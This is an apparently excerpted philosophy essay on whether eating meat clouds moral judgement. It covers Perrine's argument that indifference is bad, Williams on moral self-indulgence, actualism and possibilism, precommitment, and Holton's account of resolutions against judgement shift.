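A meat eater cannot use Clare's defence merely because he likes chicken. The defence requires a motive that it would be wrong to lose, and few people would make the world worse by losing their taste for chicken. Kwa could appeal to his devotion to his work, but he thinks his diet is a reasonable choice given his alternatives, so he isn't admitting to a wrong that needs excusing.

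Richard Yetter Chappell admits that his purchases of animal products are mostly unjustified. He could use Parfit's separate point that consequentialists should judge blame by its effects too. Blame may become less effective if people use it too often, which is a reason to reserve it for acts that the agent believes will make things much worse. Chappell would then escape blame, but buying his burger would still be a mistake.

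### Whether one person can think in both ways

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, doubted that people can easily combine admirable dispositions with utilitarian thinking. He argued that people who think differently about what to do are different kinds of people, and that utilitarians tend to miss this because they imagine that ways of thinking take up no room in the mind. In his view, a generous man can't keep the feelings that belong to generosity and also stand back from them whenever a calculation requires it.

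Williams concluded that if we want the world to contain generous and affectionate people, we must want people who will sometimes give what a utilitarian regards as the wrong answer. He then asked what was left of the claim that a man who gives such an answer acted wrongly, since he thought about the matter as people like him do and we are glad that he is like that. Parfit could reply that the strangers are still dead, and that their deaths are enough to give the word "wrong" a point.

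Cocking and Oakley (1995) raise a related objection to Railton in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*. They argue that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so a consequentialist can't become a true friend just by changing the motives he acts on. Juan may never think about the general good while he is with Linda, but his commitment to her still depends on it.

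This objection is more serious for friendship than for diet. Linda might reasonably mind that Juan's devotion has conditions, but a hen loses nothing if a vegan's concern for her is conditional, as long as it lasts. Williams's point about room in the mind is more troubling. If a woman keeps her compassion for animals because it improves her judgement, and asks at every meal whether it is still worth having, she may find it weaker each time. Railton would answer that a commitment can be real without being unconditional, and that a sensible person doesn't constantly reassess it. If he is right, she should review her diet once a year rather than at every meal.

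### Seeing animals as objects

A consequentialist can value concern for animals because of what it leads people to do, or because she thinks it is good in itself. Peter Singer gave the first kind of reason in *Practical Ethics*, in a passage that Vinding quotes. He thought it would be better to reject killing animals for food altogether, except when people need to do so to survive, because such killing "makes us think of them as objects" that we can use as we please.

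John and Sebo (2020) draw on the same idea in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*. Critics object that consequentialists must allow people to farm and eat animals whose lives are good on balance, since those animals would not otherwise exist. John and Sebo argue that consequentialism conflicts less with animal rights than it seems to, once one properly counts indirect effects. If eating animals leads people to see them as things to use, even a humane farm could do harm by influencing its customers' later decisions about animals.

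Other utilitarians have been more hopeful about kind farms. R. M. Hare and Gary Varner defended a two-level theory, in which people follow intuitive rules in everyday life and use explicit utilitarian reasoning only to choose those rules and to handle unusual cases. They thought that, at the everyday level, people could raise and kill animals for food, regard them as replaceable, and still treat them with respect. Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, argues that this case fails on its own terms and that the theory supports alternatives to animal farming. The disagreement depends partly on whether people can keep respecting an animal they regard as replaceable, which is a question for psychologists.

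The experiments give Singer partial support. The tree kangaroo study helps extend his point from slaughterers to shoppers, since thinking of an animal as food seemed to matter more than killing it. But "objects" is too strong a word, because even the students waiting for roast meat rated the animals' minds near the middle of the scale, higher than anyone would rate an object.

Nobis (2002), in *Vegetarianism and Virtue*, makes a broader argument from usefulness. Nobis replies to a consequentialist who thinks her own diet makes no difference, arguing that she should take seriously the good that comes from having and acting on virtues such as compassion, sensitivity to cruelty and resistance to injustice. Nobis also argues that if consequentialism doesn't require people to stop benefiting from very bad practices when they easily could, the theory is mistaken because it demands too little. Kwa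 would probably not accept this last step, since he thinks the amount of good at stake determines how much a theory should demand.

### Perrine's argument that indifference is bad in itself

Compassion for animals would affect few decisions made by someone like the bus driver, so arguments from its usefulness give him little reason to develop it. In *Consequentialism, Animal Ethics, and the Value of Valuing*, Timothy Perrine offers a reason that would also apply to him. Many philosophers object to Singer that farms don't respond to one person's shopping, so a single vegetarian prevents no suffering. Perrine accepts this for the sake of argument and looks for something bad in the eater that a vegetarian diet prevents.

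1. If something is bad in itself, it is worth disvaluing, for example by disliking, opposing or regretting it.
2. If something is bad, and a person reasonably believes that it is bad but fails to disvalue it, that failure is also bad in itself.
3. Wilfred knows how farms treat animals and reasonably believes that their suffering matters, but he eats meat as he always has, without any concern.
4. So each of his meals of meat involves something bad, namely his indifference to how it was produced.
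5. If he became a vegetarian, he would avoid these failures.
6. He would give up nothing of comparable moral value.
7. We ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral value.
8. So Wilfred ought to become a vegetarian.

Perrine supports the second step with an example. His dog is enjoying a run around the backyard, and he is pleased about it. His partner sees this, believes that both his pleasure and the dog's are good, and is completely unmoved. Perrine thinks this indifference is callous and bad in itself. He doesn't say the same about ignorance, because everyone is unaware of most of the good and bad things in the world. For example, a young child who doesn't know where sausages come from does nothing bad by not minding.

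The sixth step weighs Wilfred's indifference against only the pleasure he would lose by eating a tofu sandwich instead of a chicken one. If the chicken gives him five units of pleasure, the tofu gives him four and his indifference is worth minus two, the chicken lunch comes to three and the tofu lunch to four. Perrine has no way to measure the indifference, so he relies on the thought that an onlooker should be more saddened by Wilfred's lack of concern than pleased by his extra enjoyment. Someone could agree that the indifference is bad but still think it is worth only minus a half, in which case Wilfred should order the chicken.

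Perrine also allows for people who would have to give up something more important to stop eating meat. A poor mother, for example, may go on eating meat if she brings home free leftovers from work three times a week and couldn't otherwise pay for her children's medicine or heating.

The fifth step is the weakest, because the principle behind it is about attitudes, not food. Perrine imagines Regis, who eats exactly what Wilfred eats but is deeply upset at every meal about how the animals were treated. Perrine concedes that the argument does not show that Regis is at fault, but replies that hardly anyone could live like that, because people with the appropriate feelings would soon stop eating meat.

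Heather is a harder case. She is a vegetarian for her health, knows about the farms and doesn't care. Perrine says that her meals lack the badness of Wilfred's, though Heather may show the same indifference at other times, such as when watching a documentary. But Heather knows about the farms all the time, including when she eats. If knowing indifference to suffering is bad, hers seems about as bad as Wilfred's, and he would make things little better by becoming like her.

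So the argument supports caring about farm animals, but it supports vegetarianism only if one of two psychological claims is true. The first, which Perrine believes, is that people who care properly soon stop eating meat. The second is that people who stop eating meat begin to care, as Marcus Abramovitch reported of himself.

### What the argument costs, and how much it adds

A consequentialist who accepts Perrine's principle has to give up hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad. A missing attitude is neither pleasure nor displeasure. Suppose a man eats leftover chicken alone, knowing how the bird lived and not caring, and dies in his sleep that night. His meal harmed no animal, and his indifference will never affect another decision. A hedonist finds nothing bad in this, but Perrine must say something bad happened.

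Some consequentialists will not mind counting correct attitudes as good in themselves. Railton suggested that knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty are good in themselves, as well as happiness. But someone whose concern for animals began with the thought that pain is bad may be reluctant to add correct attitudes to the list.

The addition may also be small, because Perrine accepts that indifference to something terrible is usually less bad than the terrible thing itself. In the earlier invented case, a diet does one unit of direct good for animals and burdens the person by three. That one unit is roughly the suffering involved in producing her meals. If her indifference to the suffering is less bad than the suffering itself, then ending both is worth less than two units, and the diet still isn't worth the burden. By comparison, a 1% better chance of judging correctly was worth ten units.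 Perrine's reason could decide a close case, but it would do little to justify the diet for someone with Kwa's nutritional problems.

### Whether a consequentialist can call a reaction appropriate

JackM complained that people don't react badly enough to animal farming. A commenter replied that consequentialists have no concept of reacting appropriately and are concerned only with how to use their attention and willpower to reduce the most suffering. JackM answered that consequentialists should at least react the same way to acts with equally bad consequences. The commenter said this was true only if changing one's reactions had no downside.

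Perrine supplies the missing concept of an appropriate reaction, which is one that fits its object. People react appropriately when they dislike bad things and dislike worse things more. A consequentialist who also believes that fitting reactions are good in themselves can count them among the outcomes. The commenter was therefore right about hedonists, who can only call a reaction useful or useless, but not about consequentialists in general. The commenter's practical point still holds, though, because if an appropriate reaction is one good thing among many, other good things can outweigh it.

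Appropriate reactions can also differ greatly from useful ones. Nobis put the number of animals living on American factory farms at around nine billion a year. If horror should grow with the badness of what it responds to, nobody could feel enough of it, and anyone who came close would be unable to work. Adams would ask which reactions are most useful to have, and those would surely be milder. A person might feel much less horror than the farms warrant and still have some of the best motives available to her.

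### Williams on moral self-indulgence

Protecting one's own moral responses can look like vanity. Williams's essay is mainly about an accusation utilitarians make against people who refuse to do something terrible even when it would lead to a better outcome. Suppose someone orders a man to kill a prisoner and tells him that if he refuses, another person will shoot that prisoner and several more. He refuses, because at least the killing won't come about through him. A utilitarian may then accuse him of putting his own purity before the prisoners' lives.

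Williams called this the charge of moral self-indulgence and asked when it was fair. He thought that acting against the general good for a moral reason was not enough to justify it. A man who dies bravely in a pointless cause may be foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, partly because he sacrificed so much himself. The charge is fair when a person is concerned with himself in a certain way, caring less about other people than about "himself caring about other people". Williams compared a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with a man who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan.

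A person can think about his own character without being self-indulgent in this sense. A man who asks what a generous person would do, and then does it, is deliberating oddly but innocently. He becomes self-indulgent when he thinks about expressing his generosity instead of about what someone needs, and takes pleasure in having expressed it.

Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagined a man who abandons someone who depends on him, for the general welfare, because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian. An effective altruist who eats meat could be self-indulgent in a similar way. sammyboiz praised people who give up a clean conscience for better outcomes, and a person could grow fond of seeing himself as hard-headed enough to do that.

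### The charge against protecting one's judgement

Kwa's reason for valuing moral clarity is about his own mind, but the harm he wants to avoid would fall on others. Similarly, nobody calls a surgeon vain for having her eyes tested, because she does it for her patients. By Williams's standard, neither is self-indulgent as long as concern for other people really is the motive.

One test is whether such a person would defer to someone with better judgement. A donor who wants clear judgement so that she can help animals should be glad to let a wiser colleague choose the charities. If she would rather make a worse choice using her own carefully protected judgement, Williams's charge of self-indulgence begins to apply.

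Kwa's remark about reinforcing his identity as an immoral person comes closer to self-indulgence. He mentioned this identity as a cause of further dulling, which is a worry about consequences. But people enjoy having a good opinion of themselves, and a rule against eating chicken that is almost no burden is an easy way to get one. Williams gave some weight to whether a person sacrifices anything to act well, and Kwa's rule gives little evidence either way.

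Even an innocent motive can have bad effects if it takes up too much attention. Williams suggested that, with some virtues, thinking about one's own disposition tends to destroy the original motive. Someone who asks at every meal whether she is becoming more compassionate has stopped thinking about the animals. She would do better to choose her diet for the sake of clear judgement and then stop checking her progress, like Railton's tennis player, who does better when he stops focusing on winning.

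### The charge against avoiding indifference for its own sake

Wilfred is more exposed to the charge of self-indulgence if he reads Perrine and becomes a vegetarian because his own indifference is bad, since he then wants to remove a flaw in himself. Perrine discusses a similar objection, that most vegetarians would give animal suffering as their reason, not their own attitudes. Perrine answers that indifference is bad only because the animals suffer, and that a fully compassionate person would be moved by their suffering.

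That explains why Wilfred's indifference is bad, but not what moves him to change. If he thinks "I am a callous man, and I would prefer not to be", and is pleased with himself once he has improved, he is doing what Williams described. If he comes to care about the animals, their suffering is his reason, and he no longer needs Perrine's argument.

Consequentialism also gives Wilfred no special responsibility for his own attitudes. Parfit pointed out that it gives everyone the same moral aims, so if deception is bad, each person should try to reduce deception in general and not just avoid deceiving others himself. The same must be true of indifference. If Wilfred could either overcome his own indifference or persuade two equally callous friends to start caring, he should persuade the friends, other things being equal. If he insists on overcoming his own first, he is treating it as worse because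 it is his.

Wilfred can avoid the charge of self-indulgence by giving his own attitudes no more weight than anyone else's, but then Perrine's reason is about as small for him as the ceiling suggests. The argument probably works better as an onlooker's account of what is wrong with Wilfred than as his motive for giving up sausages.

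## Planning around one's own future misjudgement

If a consequentialist should give her own attitudes no more weight than anyone else's, perhaps she should also treat her own future mistakes like anyone else's, as facts to predict and plan around. Ann did this when she paid to avoid seeing a coin toss she might reason badly about. But nobody forces Ann to commit the gambler's fallacy, so it is unclear why she doesn't just look at the coin and reason well.

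Philosophers have argued about this kind of planning since the 1970s, mostly using cases where people know they will be lazy or weak. Clouded judgement is a harder case, because a person who has it usually thinks she is judging well.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who built on an earlier case by Holly Smith. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and he has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to say yes and write the review. But if he says yes, he will keep putting it off, even though he could write it. The review will then be very late or never arrive, which is worse than if he had said no.

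Actualists think he ought to say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) roughly defines their view as the claim that people ought to do an act if what would happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did anything else. Possibilists think he ought to say yes, because that is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. Both sides can agree about what he is able to do and what he will do, but they disagree about whether his predictable failure affects what he ought to do now.

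The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses people because of their own vices. Procrastinate gets out of the work that a reliable professor would have to accept. The implication is more disturbing when the vice is worse. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. If we treat tomorrow's murders as fixed, he ought to kill someone today.

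Jackson and Pargetter accepted that Procrastinate ought to say no, but they thought he also ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both. In a passage quoted in Philosophy, Etc.'s *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argued that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote it, then it would be false that saying yes leads to no review, so he would have had no obligation to say no. They can also say that the murderer violates an obligation to kill nobody. But they have to deny that if someone ought to say yes and write, he ought to say yes. And they leave Procrastinate with two incompatible instructions when he has to answer the editor.

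Possibilists have the opposite problem. If Procrastinate follows their advice and accepts, he will bring about the worst outcome, however terrible it is. They reply that he ought to accept and write, but that given that he won't write, he ought to decline. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compared this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

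This reply is consistent, but it leaves little disagreement about what Procrastinate should do. If a friend who knows him well should advise him to decline, then Procrastinate, who knows himself just as well, should presumably follow the same advice.

### An inspector accepts lunch

A safety inspector visits a factory, and the manager offers her lunch in the canteen. The lunch is harmless in itself, and talking to the staff would help her write a better report. Suppose that accepting and then judging the factory fairly is worth 10, accepting and then judging it leniently is worth −20, and refusing is worth 0. If p is the chance that she will be lenient after lunch, the expected value of accepting is:

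10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

This is positive only if p is below one third. An actualist who is unsure what she would do can accept only when it is positive. She would then accept at a 30% chance of leniency, when accepting is worth +1, and refuse at 40%, when accepting is worth −2. A possibilist says that she ought to accept and judge fairly if she can, even if the chance of leniency is 90%.

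Actualists assume there is already a fact about what she would do after lunch, and that she uses probabilities only because she doesn't know it. Some philosophers think free choices leave the future open, so no such fact exists yet. *Probabilism* develops a third view for these philosophers, in which probabilities replace such facts.

The actualist's rule is only as good as her estimate of p. An inspector may well underestimate it, like the doctors who were sure that drug companies didn't influence them. If she puts p at 10% when it is really 50%, she expects lunch to be worth 7, but it is actually worth −5. She would do better to look up how often other inspectors passed factories that had fed them.

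### Whether she can judge fairly

The possibilist answer holds only if the inspector can judge fairly after lunch, and "can" has more than one meaning. Smith came to think the useful question was whether a person would do the later act if she now wanted to. Procrastinate might pass this test, if all he lacks is a firm decision. The inspector fails it because before lunch she wants to judge fairly, afterwards she still wants to, and she is lenient anyway.

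A possibilist could answer that nothing stops her from writing "blocked" next to the fire exit. That is true, but she looks at the exit and honestly thinks it is clear enough. Because her error is partly ignorance, and she isn't avoiding an obligation by planning to misbehave, the complaint about excusing vice is weaker in her case than in Procrastinate's. The complaint becomes somewhat stronger if she would rather not look closely at the exit.

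Douglas Portmore has defended a compromise called securitism, which treats what an agent will do later as fixed only when she can't settle it now. Philosophy, Etc. (2009) explains that a later act is among an agent's present options if she can decide on it now and the decision will be effective. On this view, a professor who would break his promise only because he intends to break it has no excuse, since he could intend to keep it. The inspector should accept lunch if deciding now to be fair would make her fair later, and refuse if it wouldn't.

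Securitism still excuses people whose vices are too entrenched for a decision to overcome. Travis Timmerman therefore prefers a hybrid view, which includes a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. The act remains wrong, so her failings don't excuse it. This seems to describe the murderer's position fairly.

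Suppose that eating beef is good for Thomas Kwa's health and slightly clouds his judgement about charities, but that he could still judge them correctly. Under possibilism, he ought to do whatever is part of the best series of acts he can perform. That series includes eating the beef and judging correctly, so the clouding gives him no reason to avoid beef. Someone who thinks it does give him a reason must reject possibilism, argue that the clouding makes correct judgement impossible for him, or rely on what he ought to do *given* that he will judge badly.

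The Stanford entry describes a similar case, in which Apathetic Andy can either play video games tonight or read Peter Singer. Giving his spare money to charity tomorrow would be equally good after either evening, but he will give it only if he reads Singer. If he plays games, he will become more selfish and spend the money on more games. Possibilists have to say that it is permissible for him to play, because he *could* play and then donate. Their view lets people ignore what their conduct does to their character, which seems to me the strongest reason to doubt it here.

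Jacob Ross's case of Sally raises the question of when the prediction matters. Kidnappers are going to corrupt Sally's excellent character. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person five years from now, and the best she can do now is form an intention that will keep the number to one. But when the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Portmore's view implies that, as of now, she ought to kill one person on that day, and that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody. Ross found this unacceptable. Securitists can reply that a future self whom Sally can't control is like another person, whose choices she has to take as given.

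That reply is convincing about planning but not about the killing itself, because planning around a future error does not permit one to make it. Before lunch, the inspector can treat her later leniency as a fact, as she would if a colleague were going to write the report. But having predicted her leniency gives her no reason to ignore a blocked fire exit after lunch.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

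Economists approached the problem through people who abandon their own plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone will stick to a plan if everything turns out as she expected. Suppose a woman gives full weight to today's pleasures and half weight to any later ones. She would choose £100 today over £150 tomorrow, because the later sum is worth only £75 to her. But if the choice is between £100 in 30 days and £150 in 31, she halves both and plans to wait for the £150. On the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the £100. Strotz proved that people who weight pleasures by how far off they are will keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

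Strotz thought that a person who notices that she doesn't always follow her plans can either precommit or practise "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. The economist Peter Hammond later called consistent planning "sophisticated choice".

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates dynamic inconsistency with Hammond's example of a man considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer addiction to stopping. If he is myopic, he ignores this coming change in his preferences, starts the drug and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he sees that he wouldn't stop later, so he never starts.

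Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute man starts the drug and stops when the time comes because that was his plan, even though he would by then rather continue. In a review of the book, Morton (1992) explains that resolute choosers fit their present choices to earlier ones, whereas sophisticated choosers avoid trouble by looking ahead.

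The inspector's problem has the same structure. The table below compares the approaches if she would be lenient unless she acted to prevent it. The last row assumes that asking a colleague to write the report subtracts 2 units.

| Way of choosing | What the inspector does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Accepts lunch, expects to be fair, and is lenient | −20 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses lunch | 0 |
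| Resolute | Accepts lunch and judges fairly, as she planned | 10 |
| Precommitment | Accepts lunch and has a colleague write the report | 8 |

Resolute choice has the best result if it works. McClennen argued that resolute choosers give up less to protect themselves than sophisticated choosers do. Here the difference is the 10 units that the sophisticated inspector gives up by refusing lunch. But if an inspector only thinks she is resolute, she gets the same −20 as the myopic inspector.

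The addict knows whether he has stopped, but an inspector who resolves to be fair can break her resolution without noticing, because after lunch her lenient report looks fair to her. She needs a resolution she can check without using the judgement she distrusts. For example, she could write down before lunch that she will fail any fire exit with something in front of it. Similarly, a meat eater who resolves to give animals their due weight may fail without noticing, but he will notice if he resolves to give a third of his donations to animal charities and doesn't.

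The inspector can be resolute without accepting the most disputed part of McClennen's theory, which is that a plan can make it rational to do something you would otherwise have no reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by Gregory Kavka in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You get the money for intending to drink it, whether or not you do, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink it. McClennen and David Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink it anyway, because people who stick to such plans do better overall. Many philosophers find this absurd. The inspector's case is different because she still has a good reason to be fair when she writes her report.

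### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to free him. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, George Ainslie credits Strotz, whose earlier paper opens with the same passage from Homer, as the first theorist to explain why a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time would need such commitments. Morton suggests that Ulysses could instead sit at the tiller and ignore the song, if he knows his will is strong enough.

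The ropes that hold Ulysses would be useless if his crew could hear the song too. They have wax in their ears, so their judgement stays clear when his fails. Similarly, the inspector's colleague can protect her only if he hasn't eaten the manager's lunch. Having him write the report is worth 8, and accepting lunch and writing it herself is worth 10 − 30p, where p is her chance of being lenient, so she should ask him whenever p is above one in fifteen. She should also prefer this to refusing lunch, since it gets her most of the benefit.

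Strotz saw examples of precommitment everywhere, from Christmas savings clubs to joining the army, and thought the puzzle was why people don't do it more often. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want later or what opportunities they will have, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. For someone with Kwa's nutritional problems, a penalty for every lapse might do more harm than good if his health got worse.

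He also pointed out that people should expect to regret a precommitment, at least for a while, because otherwise it would have no purpose. So if the inspector resents her colleague's strict report that afternoon, that doesn't show she was wrong to ask him.

### The Russian nobleman

Ulysses is glad that his crew ignored him once his ship is past the Sirens, but Derek Parfit described a man who may never be glad of the precautions he took. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks "only as his corrupted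 later self".

In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), his ideals do fade. When he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She thinks nobody can release her, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

The older nobleman wants to keep his land after thinking it over, not out of weakness, and he will probably still want to keep it next year. Ulysses' crew can ask him again once the song ends, but the nobleman's wife has no similar point to wait for. A person who expects eating meat to cloud his judgement may be closer to the nobleman's position than to Ulysses', because if he is right, he will come to approve of eating it.

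In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit suggested that different views about personal identity support different moral claims. If a person is a series of selves, the wife's reason for refusing is easier to understand, because she made her promise to someone else. But this also weakens the young man's claim, because if the older man is another person, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance, and it isn't obvious that he had any right to.

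Strotz had run into the same difficulty with irrevocable trusts, where it is unclear whose wishes should count if the person who set up the trust later wants to cancel it. He thought a person over time was like an endless series of individuals, so we could no longer decide what to do by respecting "the consumer's" choices. Whether the earlier or the later self is right depends on a standard for judging the change, which has to come from somewhere other than the promise.

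The young man might have done better to ask his wife to let him cancel the gift only for a reason that would have persuaded him when he asked for her promise. Under the promise she made, she must refuse even if he has discovered that the gift would ruin the peasants, perhaps because the land carries huge debts. His younger self would have wanted to know that. With the other promise, she would have to judge whether he had learned something new or only lost his ideals, which is difficult, but she is in a better position to do so than he is.

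### Holton on judgement shift

Most people have no one to hold them to their earlier decisions, so they make resolutions. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton explains how a resolution might work and why keeping it might be rational.

Alida Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) quotes Holton's claim that temptation frequently works by "corrupting one's judgement". A smoker who believes that he shouldn't have another cigarette goes to a party and decides that one more would be fine, and for the moment he really believes it. Holton calls this judgement shift. Philosophers had usually described people who give in to temptation as still believing that they shouldn't.

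His evidence includes an experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller in which children could have a sweet they liked less straight away or wait for one they liked more. According to Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, when children had rated the two sweets as close in value, those who were strongly tempted to take the immediate one tended to lower their opinion of the one they had originally preferred.

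The result fits Holton's account, but it is limited evidence for his claim that temptation *normally* shifts judgement in adults. A child might also have learned something by waiting, such as how unpleasant it is, and sensibly decided that the better sweet wasn't worth it. The students who attributed less mind to animals while waiting for roast beef are a closer parallel for diet, though nobody asked them whether they ought to eat it.

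If Holton is right, trying to follow one's best judgement at the moment of temptation is no protection, because temptation changes that judgement. He thinks a resolution has two parts. A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke, and also intends not to let later desires change his mind. When he wants a cigarette, he doesn't reconsider what to do, or even what would be best. His judgement stays the same because he doesn't reconsider it, though it would change if he did.

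Holton's 2009 lecture handout *Strength of Will* sets out the principle that I should reconsider a decision if I now believe that I would reasonably change my mind on doing so. This principle would make it irrational to keep to the decision without reconsidering, so Holton's account requires him to reject it. The smoker knows before the party that he would find a cigarette reasonable if he reopened the question there, and for Holton that is why he should not reopen it.

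### The objection that good reasons get shut out

A person who refuses to reconsider may also miss good reasons to change his mind. Suppose a man resolves to run every morning and then tears a muscle. He would be foolish to run on it just because he had promised himself not to reconsider. Likewise, the inspector who has decided to fail any exit with something in front of it might have good reason to pass one if he learns that a delivery driver had left a trolley there for two minutes.

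Holton replies that a resolution should make people reluctant to reconsider, but not unable to. The runner should ignore his tiredness and the warm bed, because he made the resolution to resist them. He should reconsider if circumstances change so much that running no longer serves its purpose, for example if he tears a muscle. He can also remind himself why he resolved to run without asking whether he should still do it. Holton thinks people do better with habits like these than by deciding afresh each time.

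This works for the runner because he can easily tell a torn muscle from the wish to stay in a warm bed. It is harder for the inspector if the manager tells her about the trolley over lunch. What he says may be true and important, but she may believe it because she likes him. She could write it down and check it with the driver. Then she could use the information without relying on how convincing he sounded.

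Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* discusses Holton's disagreement with Michael Bratman over when a person should reconsider a plan. Bratman thinks it matters how one will see things later, and generally advises against abandoning a plan if one will regret doing so. This is good advice for a smoker, who will probably regret smoking the next morning. It helps much less when a person's judgement stays clouded. The nobleman who keeps his land and the person who gives up being vegan and gradually stops caring about hens may never regret it. Holton's account has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on later regret.

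Liberman raises a different difficulty. If temptation can undermine the intention not to smoke, why can't it equally undermine the intention not to reconsider? The smoker may decide that tonight is an exception to both. Holton replies in part that sticking to a resolution takes an effort of willpower as well as a second intention. Ferrero (2012) agrees with this in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. But effort is more useful against a craving someone can feel than against a distortion he doesn't notice.

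Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution gives a person a new reason to keep it, much as a promise does. The smoker would then still have a reason to refuse the cigarette after his judgement had shifted. Critics worry that people could create reasons for doing silly things just by resolving to do them. The comparison with promises also raises the nobleman's problem, because the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. If I promise myself to avoid beef, I can release myself when I want beef, which is why the nobleman gave that power to his wife.

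All of these methods assume that the person judged well when he made the plan. This is reasonable for Ulysses, who has himself tied up before he can hear the Sirens. Strotz similarly trusted people to decide how much to save if the saving would start a couple of years later, because they would not be giving up any immediate pleasure. A meat eater could use this advice by choosing in January what he will eat from June. This would keep the smell of tonight's dinner from influencing his choice, but thirty years of eating meat might still affect his judgement.

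A resolution protects whatever judgement a person had when he made it, including a mistaken one. A meat eater who concluded years ago that his diet didn't matter, and has refused to think about it since, may be just as resolute as a vegan who won't discuss making an exception. On Holton's view, both should reconsider if the resolution's purpose no longer applies or the facts have changed. New information about pigs might count as such a change for the meat eater, but he may have avoided reading it.

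## Whether partial commitments keep moral judgement clear

Many people who have doubts about meat decide to give up only some of it. Thomas Kwa gave up chicken and some eggs. Others skip meat on certain days, try a month without it, or eat it only when they are out. Kwa thought his rule gave his moral judgement part of the clarity that a vegan diet would. Eating less meat should help if the amount a person eats is what clouds their judgement. But if any reason to think well of eating meat is enough to cloud it, someone who gives up chicken and keeps eating beef may judge no more clearly than before.

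### Four ways of stopping short

Kwa's rule covers some animals completely and others not at all. He no longer gains anything by believing that chickens feel little, so he can read about chicken farms without worrying about what he eats. But he still gains by believing this about cows. The rule may also give him a new excuse, that he has already dealt with the worst foods. By his own estimate he has, so it is hard to tell when he is using this as an excuse.

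Someone who eats meat only at weekends practises abstaining five days a week, and each of those days may remind her why she does it. The students waiting for roast beef lowered their opinion of cattle or sheep just before a meal. If clouding is always that brief, she can choose her charities on a weekday and judge them as well as a vegetarian would. But if a standing wish to keep eating meat clouds her judgement, it does so all week.

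A month's trial gives a person a second point of view to compare with her usual one. It may also change how she feels, as Becker's volunteers reported when they cut down on meat. But if she gives up lamb for January and expects to eat it again on 1 February, she has a reason all month not to discover anything that would stop her. She could leave open what she will do afterwards and, on the last day of the month, write down what she thinks of eating lamb before she has any.

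The remaining kind of partial commitment is a strict rule with named exceptions. Jess, a vegetarian who wrote *Should I be vegan?* for the Effective Altruism Forum, had tried eating dairy and eggs only "occasionally", but the occasions became increasingly frequent. Jess considered buying and cooking only vegan food at home, eating animal products only when out, and setting regular dates to check whether the rule had held. Such a rule leaves less to argue about at each meal. Jess still worried that it might slip, or that eating cheese in restaurants would keep Jess wanting it.

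One commenter had managed without specific rules. This person was about 95% vegetarian for five years, eating meat roughly once a month, mostly at family holidays, on journeys with no filling alternative, or when the meat was about to be thrown away. Telling everyone "I'm vegetarian" helped, because it was then embarrassing to treat every friend's birthday as a special occasion. The exceptions stayed rare because other people were watching, but that may protect judgement less than it protects conduct, since a person can feel embarrassed about eating a burger and still think there is nothing wrong with it.

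### How much clarity a partial rule has to provide

Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up meat completely costs a woman 10 units and improves her later judgement by an amount worth 12. A partial rule costs her 1 unit and gets her a share, s, of that improvement. Leaving aside the direct effect on animals, the values are:

Full abstention: 12 − 10 = 2

Partial rule: 12s − 1

The partial rule is better than doing nothing if 12s is more than 1, which means s must be above 1/12, or about 8%. It is better than giving up meat altogether if 12s − 1 is more than 2, which means s must be above 1/4. A rule that provides a third of the clarity is worth 3, so she should prefer it to giving up meat altogether.

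The share of the clarity she gets, s, is much harder to determine. Suppose her rule is to avoid chicken, which accounts for 80% of the suffering behind her meals, 30% of her meals with meat, and only 10% of the difficulty she would have in giving up meat. That 10% is why the rule's burden is 1 and not 10. The value of s then depends on what clouds her judgement.

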